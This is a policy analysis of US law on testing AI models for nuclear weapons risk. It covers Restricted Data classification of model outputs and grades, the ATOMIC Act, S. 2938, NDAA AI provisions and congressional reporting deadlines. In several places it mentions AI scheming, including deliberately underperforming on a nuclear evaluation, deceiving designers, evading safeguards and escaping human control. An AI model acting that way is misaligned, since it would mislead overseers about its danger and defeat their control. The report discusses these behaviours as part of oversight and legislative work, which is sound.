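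Zhang and Henderson argue in *AI “Born Secret”?* that a model which gives instructions for building a nuclear bomb may well be communicating Restricted Data, violating the Atomic Energy Act, even if it assembled the instructions from public sources. They also suggest that an open-weight model could itself be "born secret" if users can retrieve nuclear information from its parameters. For a closed model, whose developer can filter its outputs, perhaps only the outputs would be secret.

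Both conclusions are inferences, and the second goes further than the first. The criminal provision applies to "information involving or incorporating Restricted Data", which could describe a file of parameters. It also lists a "model" among the things a person might disclose, although Congress presumably meant a physical one in 1954. But no court has decided whether a company "communicates" what its chatbot writes for a user, or whether a set of numbers that no one can read directly counts as data about weapon design.

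### United States v. Progressive

The closest a court has come to these questions is a case about a magazine article. In February 1979 the managing editor of *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin, asked the Energy Department to verify the technical accuracy of an article by freelance writer Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. Officials replied that the article contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those portions. The government sued when the magazine decided to publish anyway.

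On 26 March, District Judge Robert Warren (1979), in *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, granted a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that holds until the court decides the case. He believed it was the first order of its kind against a publication in American history. He accepted that some of the information had appeared in scattered public sources, but found that the article also contained concepts that were not public and was more complete and accurate than anything in print. He concluded that the Act's ban on communicating Restricted Data covers publishing in a magazine and applies to journalists who have never held a clearance.

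Warren worried that a medium-sized country could use the article to avoid dead ends and get a hydrogen bomb sooner. AI testers would now call this uplift. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industrial base. He also reasoned that a wrongful injunction would damage press freedom in a way a later court could repair, while wrongful publication might contribute to a nuclear war.

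The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to Senator John Glenn to point out published sources that revealed the same secret. The Energy Department classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it, according to *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, an entry in MTSU's encyclopedia of the First Amendment. A newspaper then printed another letter, from a private citizen, Charles Hansen, to Senator Charles Percy. The government gave up. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dated 1 October, contains only the word "dismissed". The magazine published the article in November.

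The case is therefore weak authority for applying "born secret" to private companies. A single trial judge ruled at a preliminary stage, his decision does not bind other courts, and no appeals court reviewed his reasoning. He also relied on a finding that the article contained concepts that were not already public. The government would have a stronger case if a model worked out a missing step, which would be closer to what Morland did, than if it only gathered well-known facts into a convenient summary.

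Zhang and Henderson criticize Warren's handling of the defendants' state of mind. The Act requires "reason to believe" that someone will use the data to injure the United States or help another country, and in their reading he assumed this once the government had shown that the article could do harm. If a court reasoned the same way about AI, a developer's public warnings that its models might soon pose nuclear risks could count against it. Zhang and Henderson also question whether restricting information is the right tool when people without access to secrets can reconstruct it. By contrast, *Governing AI R&D* (2025), a legal analysis of ways to constrain dangerous AI, treats the Act as an administrative precedent for classifying AI research.

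The lawsuit also confirmed the information it was meant to protect. Without it, readers of Morland's article would have had only a freelance writer's word that his account was right. But to win the injunction, the government submitted an affidavit in which the physicist Hans Bethe said that the manuscript described the essential design and operation of thermonuclear weapons. Grading a model's answers about nuclear weapons poses the same problem, because marking an answer correct confirms the information in it.

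### The prompt, the answer, the grade and the score

Suppose, absurdly, that the paint color on one part of a nuclear weapon matters, that American designers use blue, and that the Energy Department's classification guide lists the color as Restricted Data. Guesses in published books include blue, green and red, and no official has commented. An NNSA tester asks a model which color designers use and why.

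The prompt contains no secret, and anyone could have written it. If the tester had added "given that the part is blue", the prompt would be Restricted Data under the guide. A hundred neutral questions are harder to classify, because the selection shows what weapons designers think is important. The rule on collections would probably allow a classifier to treat the whole set as secret, but this is an inference, since the published presumptions do not mention AI tests.

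The model answers "blue" and gives a plausible reason. The steps that follow are settled. Testers must protect the answer at the highest level it might require until a trained classifier compares it with the guide. The classifier marks it Restricted Data, whether or not the model was guessing. If the guide didn't cover paint, the answer would go to the Director of the Office of Classification. The Director would have 30 days to say whether existing guidance covers it and up to 90 days from receiving it to report an initial decision. The department would protect the answer as at least Secret in the meantime.

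Suppose a weapon's color is secret, and one model correctly says it is blue while a second says green. The wrong answer reveals nothing about the weapon by itself, but if the testers released wrong answers and withheld right ones, a reader could work out that the color was blue. The testers therefore have good reason to withhold both, although the regulation does not specifically address wrong answers.

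The grader writes "correct" next to "blue". The word contains no design information, but it turns one of three public guesses into a fact confirmed by someone who knows. Even "incorrect" next to "green" would leave only two possibilities. The Code of Federal Regulations bars people with access to Restricted Data from confirming or expanding on the technical accuracy of suspected secrets that they see in open literature, because a comment can do further damage. An unreleased model's answer is not open literature, so applying that rule to a grader is an inference. The rule on combined facts applies more directly and leads to the same result, since "blue" and "correct" together make a classified statement.

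A test score such as 80 percent contains nothing about weapon design. How much it reveals depends on what else the reader knows. Suppose a test has ten yes-or-no questions, and an outsider knows the questions and the model's answers. There are 1,024 possible answer keys. A published score of ten leaves only one, and so does a score of zero, because every correct answer must then be the opposite of the model's. A score of five leaves 252. If the questions are secret, the outsider learns almost nothing about weapons from any of these scores but does learn how capable the model is.

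A model's score could help an adversary choose which model to use, which might justify classifying the score under the executive order. The case for calling it Restricted Data is weaker. Anthropic has published accuracy rates for its classifier, so some figures from nuclear work can be public, but the public record does not show how NNSA classifies scores from its own red-team tests.

A report that combined all four elements would take on the classification of its most sensitive part. Documents containing Restricted Data do not need marks showing which paragraphs are secret, and documents that are secret because of the rule on collections never have them. A committee could receive a report and be unable to tell which sentences its members may repeat. A classified addendum can remedy this, and under the regulation authors should use one when it is important to maximize what the public can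 see.

### Trade secrets, nondisclosure terms and test questions

An agency may withhold a finding that is entirely unclassified. The Energy Department's rules prohibit officials from classifying information as Restricted Data to restrain competition or prevent embarrassment, so a company's business information needs separate protection. The Trade Secrets Act provides some by making it a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets and other confidential business information without legal authorization, punishable by up to a year in prison and loss of their job. A developer might claim this protection for its model's parameters, its training methods or the way its safeguards work. It might also claim it for a poor test result on an unreleased product, though that claim gets weaker once the product is on sale and anyone can test it.

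A developer that lends a model can also set conditions, such as a nondisclosure agreement that requires the agency to get consent before naming the model or publishing a result. Under a cooperative research and development agreement, a common type of contract between federal laboratories and companies, the laboratory may keep resulting information confidential for up to five years, though agreements to test AI models may have other terms. These agreements do not control what an agency's employees may tell Congress. Since 2012, federal law has required the nondisclosure agreements that agencies impose on their own employees to state that they do not override existing rights to communicate with Congress.

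Agencies also have to keep test questions out of models' training data. Scale AI withheld its chemistry questions for this reason. If a tester types a question into a company's ordinary service, the company may keep it and use it to train its next model. Testing on government systems avoids this, so agencies have a reason to use them even for unclassified questions.

These grounds justify withholding different things. Concern about leaked questions supports withholding the questions and answer key, but not the overall results, which Scale AI published. A trade secret claim may support withholding a model's name until its release. Neither is a strong reason to withhold the overall score of a model already public, so an agency that does so should be able to give another reason.

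### Developers without clearances

In the paint example, an uncleared engineer at the company that built the model might ask it the same question and get the answer "blue," but NNSA would withhold the one-word finding she needs to know whether that answer is a concern.

She cannot easily find out by asking. Officials with access to the secret may not confirm it to her, and sending the answer to the Energy Department for review could lead to the kind of response that *The Progressive* received. Her company would then have to deal with possible Restricted Data on servers that many uncleared people can use. Its legal position might also be worse than before, since a government warning is good evidence of "reason to believe". A company worried mainly about liability could conclude that it is safer not to know, which is a bad incentive if developers are meant to look for these risks.

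Hiring cleared staff solves part of the problem. The U.S. Code allows the Energy Department to accept another agency's investigation and clearance, so someone who already holds a clearance does not always have to start again. But a company cannot clear its own employees, and those who get access are not allowed to share what they learn with the colleagues who train the model.

Developers depend on what NNSA can tell them at an unclassified level. Briefly's *Anthropic Has a Plan to Keep Its AI From Building a Nuclear* reports that Marina Favaro, who oversees national security policy at Anthropic, told WIRED that NNSA had tested successive Claude models in its own secure cloud and given the company feedback. Smaller companies may not have such a relationship. Zhang and Henderson argue that informal conversations may work for a handful of large laboratories, but that other developers will need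 a clear process as their models improve.

Even good feedback from the government has to be vague, because a safeguard can reveal the information it protects. Suppose the secret were the color of a paint. If NNSA told Anthropic to block the answer "blue" and allow "green" and "red", any user could discover the secret by trying all three, so the filter would have to block the whole subject of paint. This is probably one reason NNSA gave the company indicators of worrying conversations instead of a list of correct answers. It also means that when a committee asks a developer how dangerous its model is, the witness may truthfully not know what the government found.

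## Laws and bills that require evaluations and reports to Congress

A developer may not know what the government found when it tested the developer's model, so a committee that wants the finding has to get it from the agency that ran the test. Two pending bills would require the Energy Department to test the largest commercial models and report to Congress, one on nuclear risk only and the other on the risks of advanced AI in general. The AI provisions Congress has already enacted mostly concern systems the government uses, and testing whether a model does a military job well reveals little about whether it would help someone outside the government build a weapon.

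### The ATOMIC Act

Representative Maloy introduced H.R. 9965, the ATOMIC Act, on 27 July 2026 with one cosponsor, Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat. According to its official title, the bill would direct NNSA, through the Secretary of Energy, to establish an "Advanced Artificial Intelligence Nuclear Evaluation Program" (U.S. House, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act*, 2026). In early August, the American Institute of Physics' legislative tracker listed no action on the bill beyond its introduction (AIP, *AI Threat Output and Monitoring Incident Containment Act of 2026*, 2026).

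Under the ATOMIC Act, the national laboratories would test whether AI models generate sensitive nuclear information, get around their own safeguards, deceive people or behave unpredictably when the stakes are high, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Reps. Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy Introduces the ATOMIC Act* (2026). The laboratories would also develop containment protocols and technical standards. NNSA already does some of this work with companies that volunteer. The bill would require the largest developers to provide the access and technical information the tests need, so the work would no longer depend on an administration staying on good terms with each company.

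The sponsors describe the bill differently. Jacobs called its measures "common-sense guardrails", while Caprio said that letting outside researchers look at a model is "not putting guardrails on it" and that lawmakers would discuss limits later. Caprio's description fits the public summaries better, because they include a duty to provide access but no fine and no power for the Energy Department to stop a model's release.

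### What counts as an "AI nuclear incident"

The bill defines the events that its program would look for. As Deseret News paraphrased the definition, an AI nuclear incident is any of the following:

- An AI system generates technical information, instructions or help that would likely serve to develop, acquire or use a nuclear weapon or nuclear material unlawfully.
- An AI system generates Restricted Data.
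- Someone loses control of nuclear weapons, material or facilities.
- A foreign terrorist organization or foreign adversary gains unauthorized access to such a system, manipulates it or interferes with it.
- An AI system shows scheming behavior that relates to nuclear weapons, materials, facilities or stockpiles.

Useful technical help and Restricted Data only partly overlap. A specialist has to judge whether an answer would help a weapons builder, and two specialists could disagree, while whether the answer is Restricted Data depends on a legal category. If the secret color of a weapon part is blue and a model outputs "blue" by chance, the answer could count as an incident even though it helps nobody. A clear explanation that draws only on declassified material could save a beginner months of work without containing any Restricted Data. A report that gave Congress only the total number of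 incidents would count both kinds of answer together.

The count could also be hard to publish in detail, because labeling a particular answer Restricted Data would confirm the answer, as a tester's grade would. Publishing only the total would reveal much less.

The Senate bill discussed below defines scheming as behavior by an AI system to deceive the people who design or operate it, including by hiding its true capabilities. A model that deliberately did badly on a nuclear-risk evaluation would fit that definition, and its low score would make it look less dangerous than it is. A committee reading a low score would therefore need to know whether the testers checked for scheming.

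The bill covers more than weapons because it includes loss of control of nuclear facilities. Jacobs said that no one wants "another Three-Mile Island", referring to the 1979 accident at a civilian power reactor in Pennsylvania. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, not NNSA, regulates civilian reactors, and it answers to different committees. If the program studied how AI might affect power plants, committees other than the Science Committee and the Armed Services Committees would also have an interest in its reports.

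### Which developers the bill covers

Public accounts of the bill agree on two numbers but differ on how the bill uses them. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs described a test based only on investment, which covers a developer that has put $2 billion or more into AI within five years. Deseret News reported that a developer must have invested that much or used an enormous amount of computing power to train its models. It also reported that the bill defines "advanced artificial intelligence" by a threshold of 10^26 operations.

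Suppose one company has spent $3 billion but never trained a model above the threshold, while another has spent $500 million and trained one model above it. The bill covers both companies if meeting either test is enough, but neither if a developer has to meet both.

The second company is quite plausible. A chip that performs 400 trillion useful operations a second would need about 69 million hours to reach 10^26 operations. Ten thousand such chips could finish in about nine and a half months. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million, or 7 percent of $2 billion. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, but it could still cross the computing threshold long before the investment threshold.

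The two accounts would be consistent if the computing test defined the system and the investment test defined the developer. The bill would then cover only companies that meet both tests, by building an "advanced" system and having invested $2 billion. Jacobs' office refers to "the largest developers of advanced AI systems" and then gives the investment figure, which supports this reading. But this is an inference from summaries. Only the bill's text can settle the point, and ExchangeMonitor reported on 29 July that it was not yet available.

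The computing threshold is almost certainly a total number of operations, although Deseret News gave it as operations "per second". That rate would be 100 million times the speed of an exascale supercomputer, which performs 10^18 operations a second. The Senate bill applies the same number to the total computing power used in training, as did President Biden's Executive Order 14110.

Critics could object that a small or foreign company might build the most dangerous model. When Deseret News raised smaller companies with Caprio, he argued that DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had learned from the answers of larger American models. On this view, testing the large models also tests many of the small ones. This kind of training, called distillation, can pass on a model's knowledge, but it does not reliably pass on refusals, and the smaller developer can add specialized training. A good result for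 a large model would therefore be weak evidence about a copy, particularly if the copy has open weights.

The bill would also protect companies' trade secrets and proprietary business information. Federal employees already face criminal penalties for disclosing such material without authorization. How much the new protection would add depends on whether it covers test results as well as code and training methods. If it covered results, a developer could ask the Energy Department to leave its model's name out of anything the public sees.

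### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, had introduced a much broader bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), ten months earlier, on 29 September 2025. The ATOMIC Act looks like a narrower version of it. Both bills would create a seven-year evaluation program at the Energy Department with a nearly identical name, use the 10^26 threshold and include scheming in the evaluations.

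The text of S. 2938 on the U.S. Congress website contains no investment test. It covers anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies an advanced system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The bill could also cover a small company that extensively retrained a very large open-weight model, even if another company had paid for the original training.

The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition of an advanced system, but it would take effect only if Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it. This keeps control with Congress but makes the definition slow to change, even as developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computing power.

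Each covered developer would have to take part in the program. On request, it would also have to give the Secretary whatever the tests require, which may include:

- the system's underlying code
- its training data
- its weights, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training
- detailed information about its design and how the developer trained it

Access to the weights would let the laboratories run a model on their own classified machines and retrain it as someone who stole it might. It would also give the government copies of several companies' most valuable property, and the bill has no section on how the department must protect them.

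A developer that did not comply could not deploy its system. The bill defines deployment as any release, sale or other provision of access outside the developer's custody, including open-source releases. The fine is at least $1 million for each day of a violation, with no maximum. By comparison, cooperation under EO 14409 is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty.

The bill bars the release of a model only if its developer does not take part in the testing. A developer that handed over everything the Secretary requested could legally release a model that had performed alarmingly in every test, because the bill does not let the Secretary block a release over bad results. The bill therefore does not create a licensing system, although it requires the Secretary to recommend licensing requirements to Congress later.

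The bill would give the department 90 days after enactment to set up the program, but it does not delay the bar on deployment to match. Read strictly, it would prohibit new releases until the program existed. This flaw is presumably unintentional, and an amendment could easily fix it.

### How the Senate program would test models

The program would offer "standardized and classified testing" to collect data on how likely each system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated malicious actors, and techniques that match or exceed those real attackers are likely to use. Where feasible, the program would also arrange classified assessments by independent third parties and "blind" evaluations. The bill does not define a blind evaluation, but in other fields the term usually means that graders do not know whose work they are judging.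 This would help here because a grader might expect more from a famous model.

The bill's list of adverse incidents is broad but does not mention nuclear weapons. It includes the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist organization weaponizes a system, threats to critical infrastructure, scheming, and "significant erosion" of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labor markets. It also includes loss of control, which the bill defines to cover any behavior contrary to a system's instructions. Under that wording, it would be a loss-of-control incident if a chatbot wrote 300 words when a user asked for 200. A yearly total of incidents would mean little unless the testers separated serious incidents from trivial ones.

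The bill would entitle participants to a formal report on their own results that identifies the risks and safety measures the program evaluated. This is clearer than EO 14409, which lets officials share assessments "as appropriate". But the bill does not change the rules on Restricted Data, so a company's engineers might not be allowed to read the nuclear section of its report.

The program would also help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach "artificial superintelligence", which the bill defines as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed human thinking in most fields, and potentially modify itself in ways that escape human control. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, the program would develop options for preventing or managing it, including "potential nationalization". The department studying these options would also receive model weights from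 developers who may fear nationalization.

S. 2938 went to the Commerce Committee, but its contents have reappeared in draft legislation from the office of Sen. Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican. Two section headings in the draft's title "Risk-Based Framework for AI Systems" match those in S. 2938 on the duty to participate and the evaluation program. The draft also covers AI companions for minors, developers' liability and the relationship between federal and state law. A testing program that would not pass alone can pass as part of a large package, but opposition to the other parts can also defeat it.

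### What the two bills would send to Congress

The ATOMIC Act would require the Energy Department to report within a year on the trends, capabilities and risks it had observed, and to recommend whether Congress should pass further legislation. The department would then provide annual updates for the rest of the program's seven years.

S. 2938 calls for a recommendation on how the federal government should oversee advanced AI, based on the test data. The Secretary would have 360 days to submit it and would have to update it at least once a year. It would have to:

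- summarize test outcomes, including weaponization potential, self-replication and scheming
- recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements
- outline proposals for monitoring AI hardware and cloud computing
- propose ways to keep the rules current as algorithms and systems improve
- suggest any new office, agency or funding that permanent oversight would need
- evaluate the potential for tested systems to escape human oversight or threaten humanity, the economy or civil liberties

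If S. 2938 became law on 1 March 2027, the program would have to exist by 30 May 2027 and the recommendation would be due by 24 February 2028. That would leave about nine months to obtain models, test them and write a national regulatory plan. With annual updates, Congress would receive seven documents, the last due on 24 February 2034, five days before the program ended.

The Senate bill directs the Secretary to submit the plan "to Congress" and names no committee. Rep. Sara Jacobs's office also mentions only Congress when describing the ATOMIC Act's reports. When a law names no committee, an agency normally addresses its report to the Speaker of the House and the President of the Senate, whose offices refer it to committees by subject. In the House, the Science, Energy and Commerce, and Armed Services Committees could all claim an interest in a report on AI and nuclear weapons, so the committee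 that wrote the law might not be the first to receive the results.

S. 2938 also omits the common clause requiring an unclassified report with an optional classified annex. The Secretary could submit an unclassified plan, a classified one or a mix of the two. Because the bill requires classified tests and a plan that draws "directly" on their data, the simplest way to comply would be to classify the whole plan. The Secretary would have a political reason not to, since Congress could hardly debate a licensing system in public if the only argument for it were secret. Sponsors' accounts of the ATOMIC Act also don't say whether its reports would be classified, so it would be worth checking the final text for a standard clause on this.

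Neither the Senate text nor the public summaries of the House bill call for separate results for each model. A report could therefore satisfy a duty to describe trends by stating that "several frontier models" had improved at weapons-related tasks. Members of Congress would then know that the risk was growing but not which companies to question.

An annual schedule is also poorly suited to urgent findings. Suppose the laboratories sent their first report on 1 March 2028 and discovered a week later that a model already on sale gave substantial help with a weapon. The next required report would be almost a year away. S. 2938 defines an adverse incident but does not require the Secretary to notify Congress when one occurs, and the summaries of the ATOMIC Act mention no such duty. The Secretary would still have a general duty under the Atomic Energy Act to keep committees informed, but that duty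 has no fixed deadline. If lawmakers want to hear sooner, they would need to add a clause requiring notice, for example to named committees within seven days of a confirmed finding.

### AI provisions in the fiscal 2026 defense act

The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal 2026, Public Law 119-60, which President Trump signed in December 2025, includes several AI provisions. Lawmakers often attach other measures to the NDAA, the annual defense law, because it nearly always passes.

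Section 1533 requires the Defense Department to form a team by 1 June 2026 to assess and oversee the AI models it uses. The department must write a standard assessment framework by 1 June 2027 and assess its major AI systems by 1 January 2028.

Some of those systems run on commercial models, so it is easy to confuse these assessments with NNSA's red-teaming. Suppose the Army buys a company's model to summarize maintenance records. The Army would test whether the summaries are accurate and whether an outsider could tamper with the system. NNSA would test whether the same model helps a stranger design a weapon. A model can do well on one kind of assessment and poorly on the other. For example, a model that refuses every question about explosives may be safe for the public but useless to a bomb disposal unit. A committee that receives an assessment needs to know which of these things the testers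 examined.

Section 1535 requires the department to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee to study advanced AI, including systems that might match human abilities in most fields, and what such systems would mean for the armed forces. A report on this work is due to the congressional defense committees (the Armed Services Committees and the defense appropriators) by 31 January 2027. The report could discuss commercial models at length, but section 1535 does not require testing them for weapons risk.

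Apollo Research's *AI Security in the NDAA* (2025) offers one way to make assessments of the government's own systems more useful. Apollo, which tests AI models for deceptive behavior, recommended that the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies add two kinds of evaluation to their existing procedures, one to test whether a model schemes and the other to test whether its operators can keep it under control. Testers would compare the results with failure rates that officials had set in advance in each program's test plan.

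Setting the acceptable failure rate before testing makes it harder to explain away a bad result and shows how much testing a claim needs. If officials would accept one failure in 1,000 uses, testers would need about 3,000 independent trials without a failure to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is no higher. A report that gave the accepted rate, the number of trials and the number of failures would let a committee check the conclusion without seeing the test questions. None of the provisions in this comparison is known to require all three figures.

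Section 3117 restricts NNSA's spending on AI. According to the U.S. Code text reproduced by CustomsMobile, money for AI technologies, programs to develop or manage their use, and the associated computing hardware "may only be used to support the nuclear security missions" of NNSA. The section does not require tests or reports, but it may limit how much NNSA can contribute to broader AI projects, such as the administration's Genesis Mission for AI in science.

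Tests of whether commercial models could help someone build a nuclear weapon clearly fall within that limit, because preventing proliferation is one of NNSA's statutory missions. It is less clear whether tests for biological or chemical weapons do. NNSA's founding statute also tasks it with reducing the global danger from weapons of mass destruction, but section 3117 refers specifically to nuclear security. If Congress passed S. 2938 and the department wanted NNSA to run the whole program, lawyers would have to decide whether the agency could pay for the parts that concern labor markets and civil liberties. Congress could settle the question by authorizing that spending in the new law.

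The same public law contains the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal 2026, which sets policy for the intelligence agencies. Section 6603, one of its AI provisions, concerns AI that those agencies use themselves, so it does not govern the NSA's tests of companies' unreleased models under EO 14409.

Lawmakers have continued to propose separate rules for military AI. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand of New York introduced the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (S. 4656), which covers the Defense Department's own use of AI and defines incidents involving AI. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee.

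### The unfinished fiscal 2027 bills

The fiscal 2027 NDAA is the bill most likely to include new reporting provisions, but Congress had not finished it by the end of November 2026. The House passed its version in July by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The Senate has its own version, S. 4784 (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Defense, 2027*). The two chambers must agree on a single text before the President can sign it, and they often drop provisions that only one of them supports.

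Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) identified total defense spending as the largest obstacle, followed by how Congress should respond to the prospect of renewed military action against Iran. Neither dispute is about AI. Senator Tim Kaine, a Virginia Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, expected the NDAA and the defense spending bill to "get resolved at the same time", according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*, which would tie the NDAA to a difficult budget negotiation. In early December the parties had not agreed on overall spending levels, a government shutdown was possible after 11 December, and the President insisted that his $1.5 trillion defense request "cannot be cut", as Defense Daily's *Trump Says $1.5 Trillion Defense Request ‘Cannot Be Cut’* reported.

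As of 28 November, negotiators were still working on the final NDAA (Huber, 2026, *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?*). Until they finish, neither chamber's version binds an agency. The same is true of any fiscal 2027 intelligence authorization that Congress attaches to the NDAA, as it did the year before.

Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, proposed a House amendment calling for an unclassified summary within 30 days of a report. Representative Pat Harrigan, a Republican from the same state, proposed one calling for annual classified assessments of advanced AI. Members file such amendments with the House Rules Committee, which decides which ones the House may vote on. Any that pass must then stay in the bill through negotiations with the Senate. Neither of these two had the force of law at the end of November.

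Foushee's approach separates sending a report to the committees from producing a summary that more people can read. If the committees received a report on 1 March, the summary would be due by 31 March. The separate deadline gives members a specific document to demand, which the usual annex clause does not, though the summary might still go only to the committees.

A 30-day deadline for the summary could be too short for a new nuclear finding. The Energy Department's classification director can take up to 90 days to decide on information that the classification guides don't cover, so the summary might be due 60 days before anyone knows what it can include. The department could meet the deadline by leaving the finding out, and a law could require a supplement once the director has decided.

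Harrigan's amendment, dated 16 June 2026, mainly aims to keep powerful AI from spreading. It calls for officials to define AI systems whose capabilities would pose "a grave national security threat if acquired or stolen by adversaries" (U.S. House, 2026). They would review how the Energy Department handles Restricted Data and could borrow from its methods. The amendment would apply practices such as strict access controls to systems that the Atomic Energy Act may not cover, including ones whose dangers have nothing to do with nuclear weapons. It would not make a model's weights Restricted Data.

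An annual classified assessment would let the committees cleared to receive it compare findings from year to year, but on its own it would give the public no information. The two amendments could work together, with an unclassified summary following the classified assessment a month later, but negotiators could also accept one and drop the other.

The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. Any bill that has not become law by then expires, including the ATOMIC Act and S. 2938, and a member would have to reintroduce it. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to Legal 500, and they have pledged intense oversight of the Pentagon. Both bills have sponsors from both parties, so the change in control does not clearly prevent either from passing, but new committee leaders will decide whether they get a hearing.

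### The provisions compared

The table shows each provision's position at the end of November 2026. A dash marks a detail that does not apply or remains unconfirmed.

| Provision | Status | Agency | Subject | Recipient | Deadline | Recurrence | Form | Public version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC Act (H.R. 9965) | House bill | Energy Department, through NNSA | Commercial models: nuclear risk | Congress | 1 year | Yearly during a 7-year program | — | — |
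| S. 2938 | Senate bill | Energy Department | Commercial models: wide range of risks | Congress; no committee named | 360 days after enactment | At least yearly during a 7-year program | Not specified | Not required |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1533 | Law | Defense Department | Military's own AI: assessment of models | — | Framework by 1 June 2027; major systems assessed by 1 January 2028 | — | Assessment framework | — |
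| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 1535 | Law | Defense Department | Military planning for advanced AI | Congressional defense committees | 31 January 2027 | Once | Report | — |
| Fiscal 2026 NDAA, section 3117 | Law | NNSA | Limit on AI spending | — | — | — | No report | — |
| Foushee amendment | Proposed; not law | — | Summary of a report | — | 30 days after the report | — | Unclassified | Unclassified summary; publication unconfirmed |
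| Harrigan amendment | Proposed; not law | — | Advanced AI and its spread to adversaries | — | — | Yearly | Classified | — |

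## How reporting deadlines work and what happens when they are missed

A one-year deadline has no calendar date until the event that starts the year occurs, and the choice of event can move a report by months. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressionally Mandated Reports* (2020) examined 3,359 reporting requirements that Congress enacted in 2017 and 2018. Nearly all had deadlines, and these were more often counted from an event than set as a calendar date.

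### What starts the clock

Deadlines counted from enactment are the easiest to check because the date of enactment is public. A bill normally becomes law when the President signs it. The President signed the fiscal 2026 NDAA on 18 December 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*. The count begins the day after the signature. It includes weekends and holidays unless the law provides otherwise. Section 1513 of that act, on security standards for the Defense Department's AI, required a status update by 16 June 2026, according to Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*. That is 180 days after the signature.

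A fixed date tells Congress when to expect a report, but any delay in passing the law leaves the agency less time to meet it. Section 1535 gave the Defense Department until 1 April 2026 to set up its AI Futures Steering Committee, which was 104 days after the President signed the law. If he had signed on 1 February, the department would have had 59 days. Agencies are losing time in the same way on any fixed dates in the unfinished fiscal 2027 bill.

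Some deadlines depend on when an agency completes an earlier step. Foushee's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33* (2026) would require the Defense Secretary to report on the risks of the department's own advanced AI within 180 days of enactment. An unclassified summary, which the Secretary would have to publish, would be due 30 days after the Secretary submits the report, and the first annual certification would be due a year after submission. If the report were four months late, both later deadlines would also move back four months, and the department could meet them without making up the lost time.

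The most important part of a notification deadline is the wording that sets when it starts, usually at an incident or a decision. Suppose a model gives a tester an alarming answer on 1 March, and the Energy Department's classification director takes the full 90 days to decide how to classify it. A notice due seven days after the incident would have to reach Congress by 8 March, before anyone had confirmed the finding. If the seven days ran from the director's decision, the notice could arrive as late as 6 June. A law could avoid both problems by requiring a short provisional notice first and a fuller one after the review.

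The table shows how the wording changes the due date for an invented law enacted on 15 January 2027.

| Wording of the duty | Assumed event | Due date |
|---|---|---|
| 90 days after enactment | Enactment on 15 January 2027 | 15 April 2027 |
| 180 days after enactment | Enactment on 15 January 2027 | 14 July 2027 |
| 360 days after enactment | Enactment on 15 January 2027 | 10 January 2028 |
| One year after enactment | Enactment on 15 January 2027 | 15 January 2028 |
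| One year after the program starts | Program starts on 15 April 2027 | 15 April 2028 |
| Seven days after a confirmed finding | Confirmation on 3 March 2028 | 10 March 2028 |
| One year after delivery of the first report | Delivery on 15 May 2028, four months late | 15 May 2029 |

### Recurring reports and expiry dates

A law that orders a report by a certain date "and annually thereafter" is usually read as setting the same date each year, so one late report does not postpone the next. S. 2938 is looser, requiring updates to the Energy Secretary's plan "not less frequently than once every year". A Secretary who took "year" to mean a calendar year could send one update in January 2029 and the next in December 2030, 23 months later.

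Many recurring reporting duties have an expiry date, which spares agencies from writing reports that are no longer needed. Duties in appropriations acts generally expire at the end of the fiscal year unless Congress repeats them. But expiry can leave a gap in oversight. The AI Futures Steering Committee continues until 31 December 2027, 11 months after its report is due, but Basumallik and colleagues point out that it has no required product for most of that year. They suggest that Congress use letters, hearings and requests for briefings to keep it working.

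### An annual report and the pace of new models

If a one-year reporting duty became law on 15 January 2027, the first report would be due on 15 January 2028. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, maintains a capabilities index that combines scores from many benchmarks. It found in 2026 that the lead on this index changed 17 times from February 2024 through June 2026, and that the median leader stayed ahead for about seven weeks. At that rate, the lead would change about seven times in the year before the committees received the first report.

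Results for a particular model could take longer to arrive. If the laboratories stopped testing on 30 September 2027 to leave time for writing and classification review, a model released the next day would first appear in the report due on 15 January 2029. That is more than 15 months after its release, or nine to ten times the median period a model spends in the lead. These changes of leader show how quickly a list of tested models goes out of date, but they do not each represent a new weapons risk, because the index measures general ability and a new leader may be only slightly better than the last.

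Annual reports would rarely arrive in time to warn Congress before a release. If release dates are unrelated to the reporting schedule, a report has about an 8 percent chance of arriving during a 30-day period of government access under EO 14409. A notice due within seven days of confirming a problem could reach Congress before the release if testers confirmed the problem in the first 23 days of that period.

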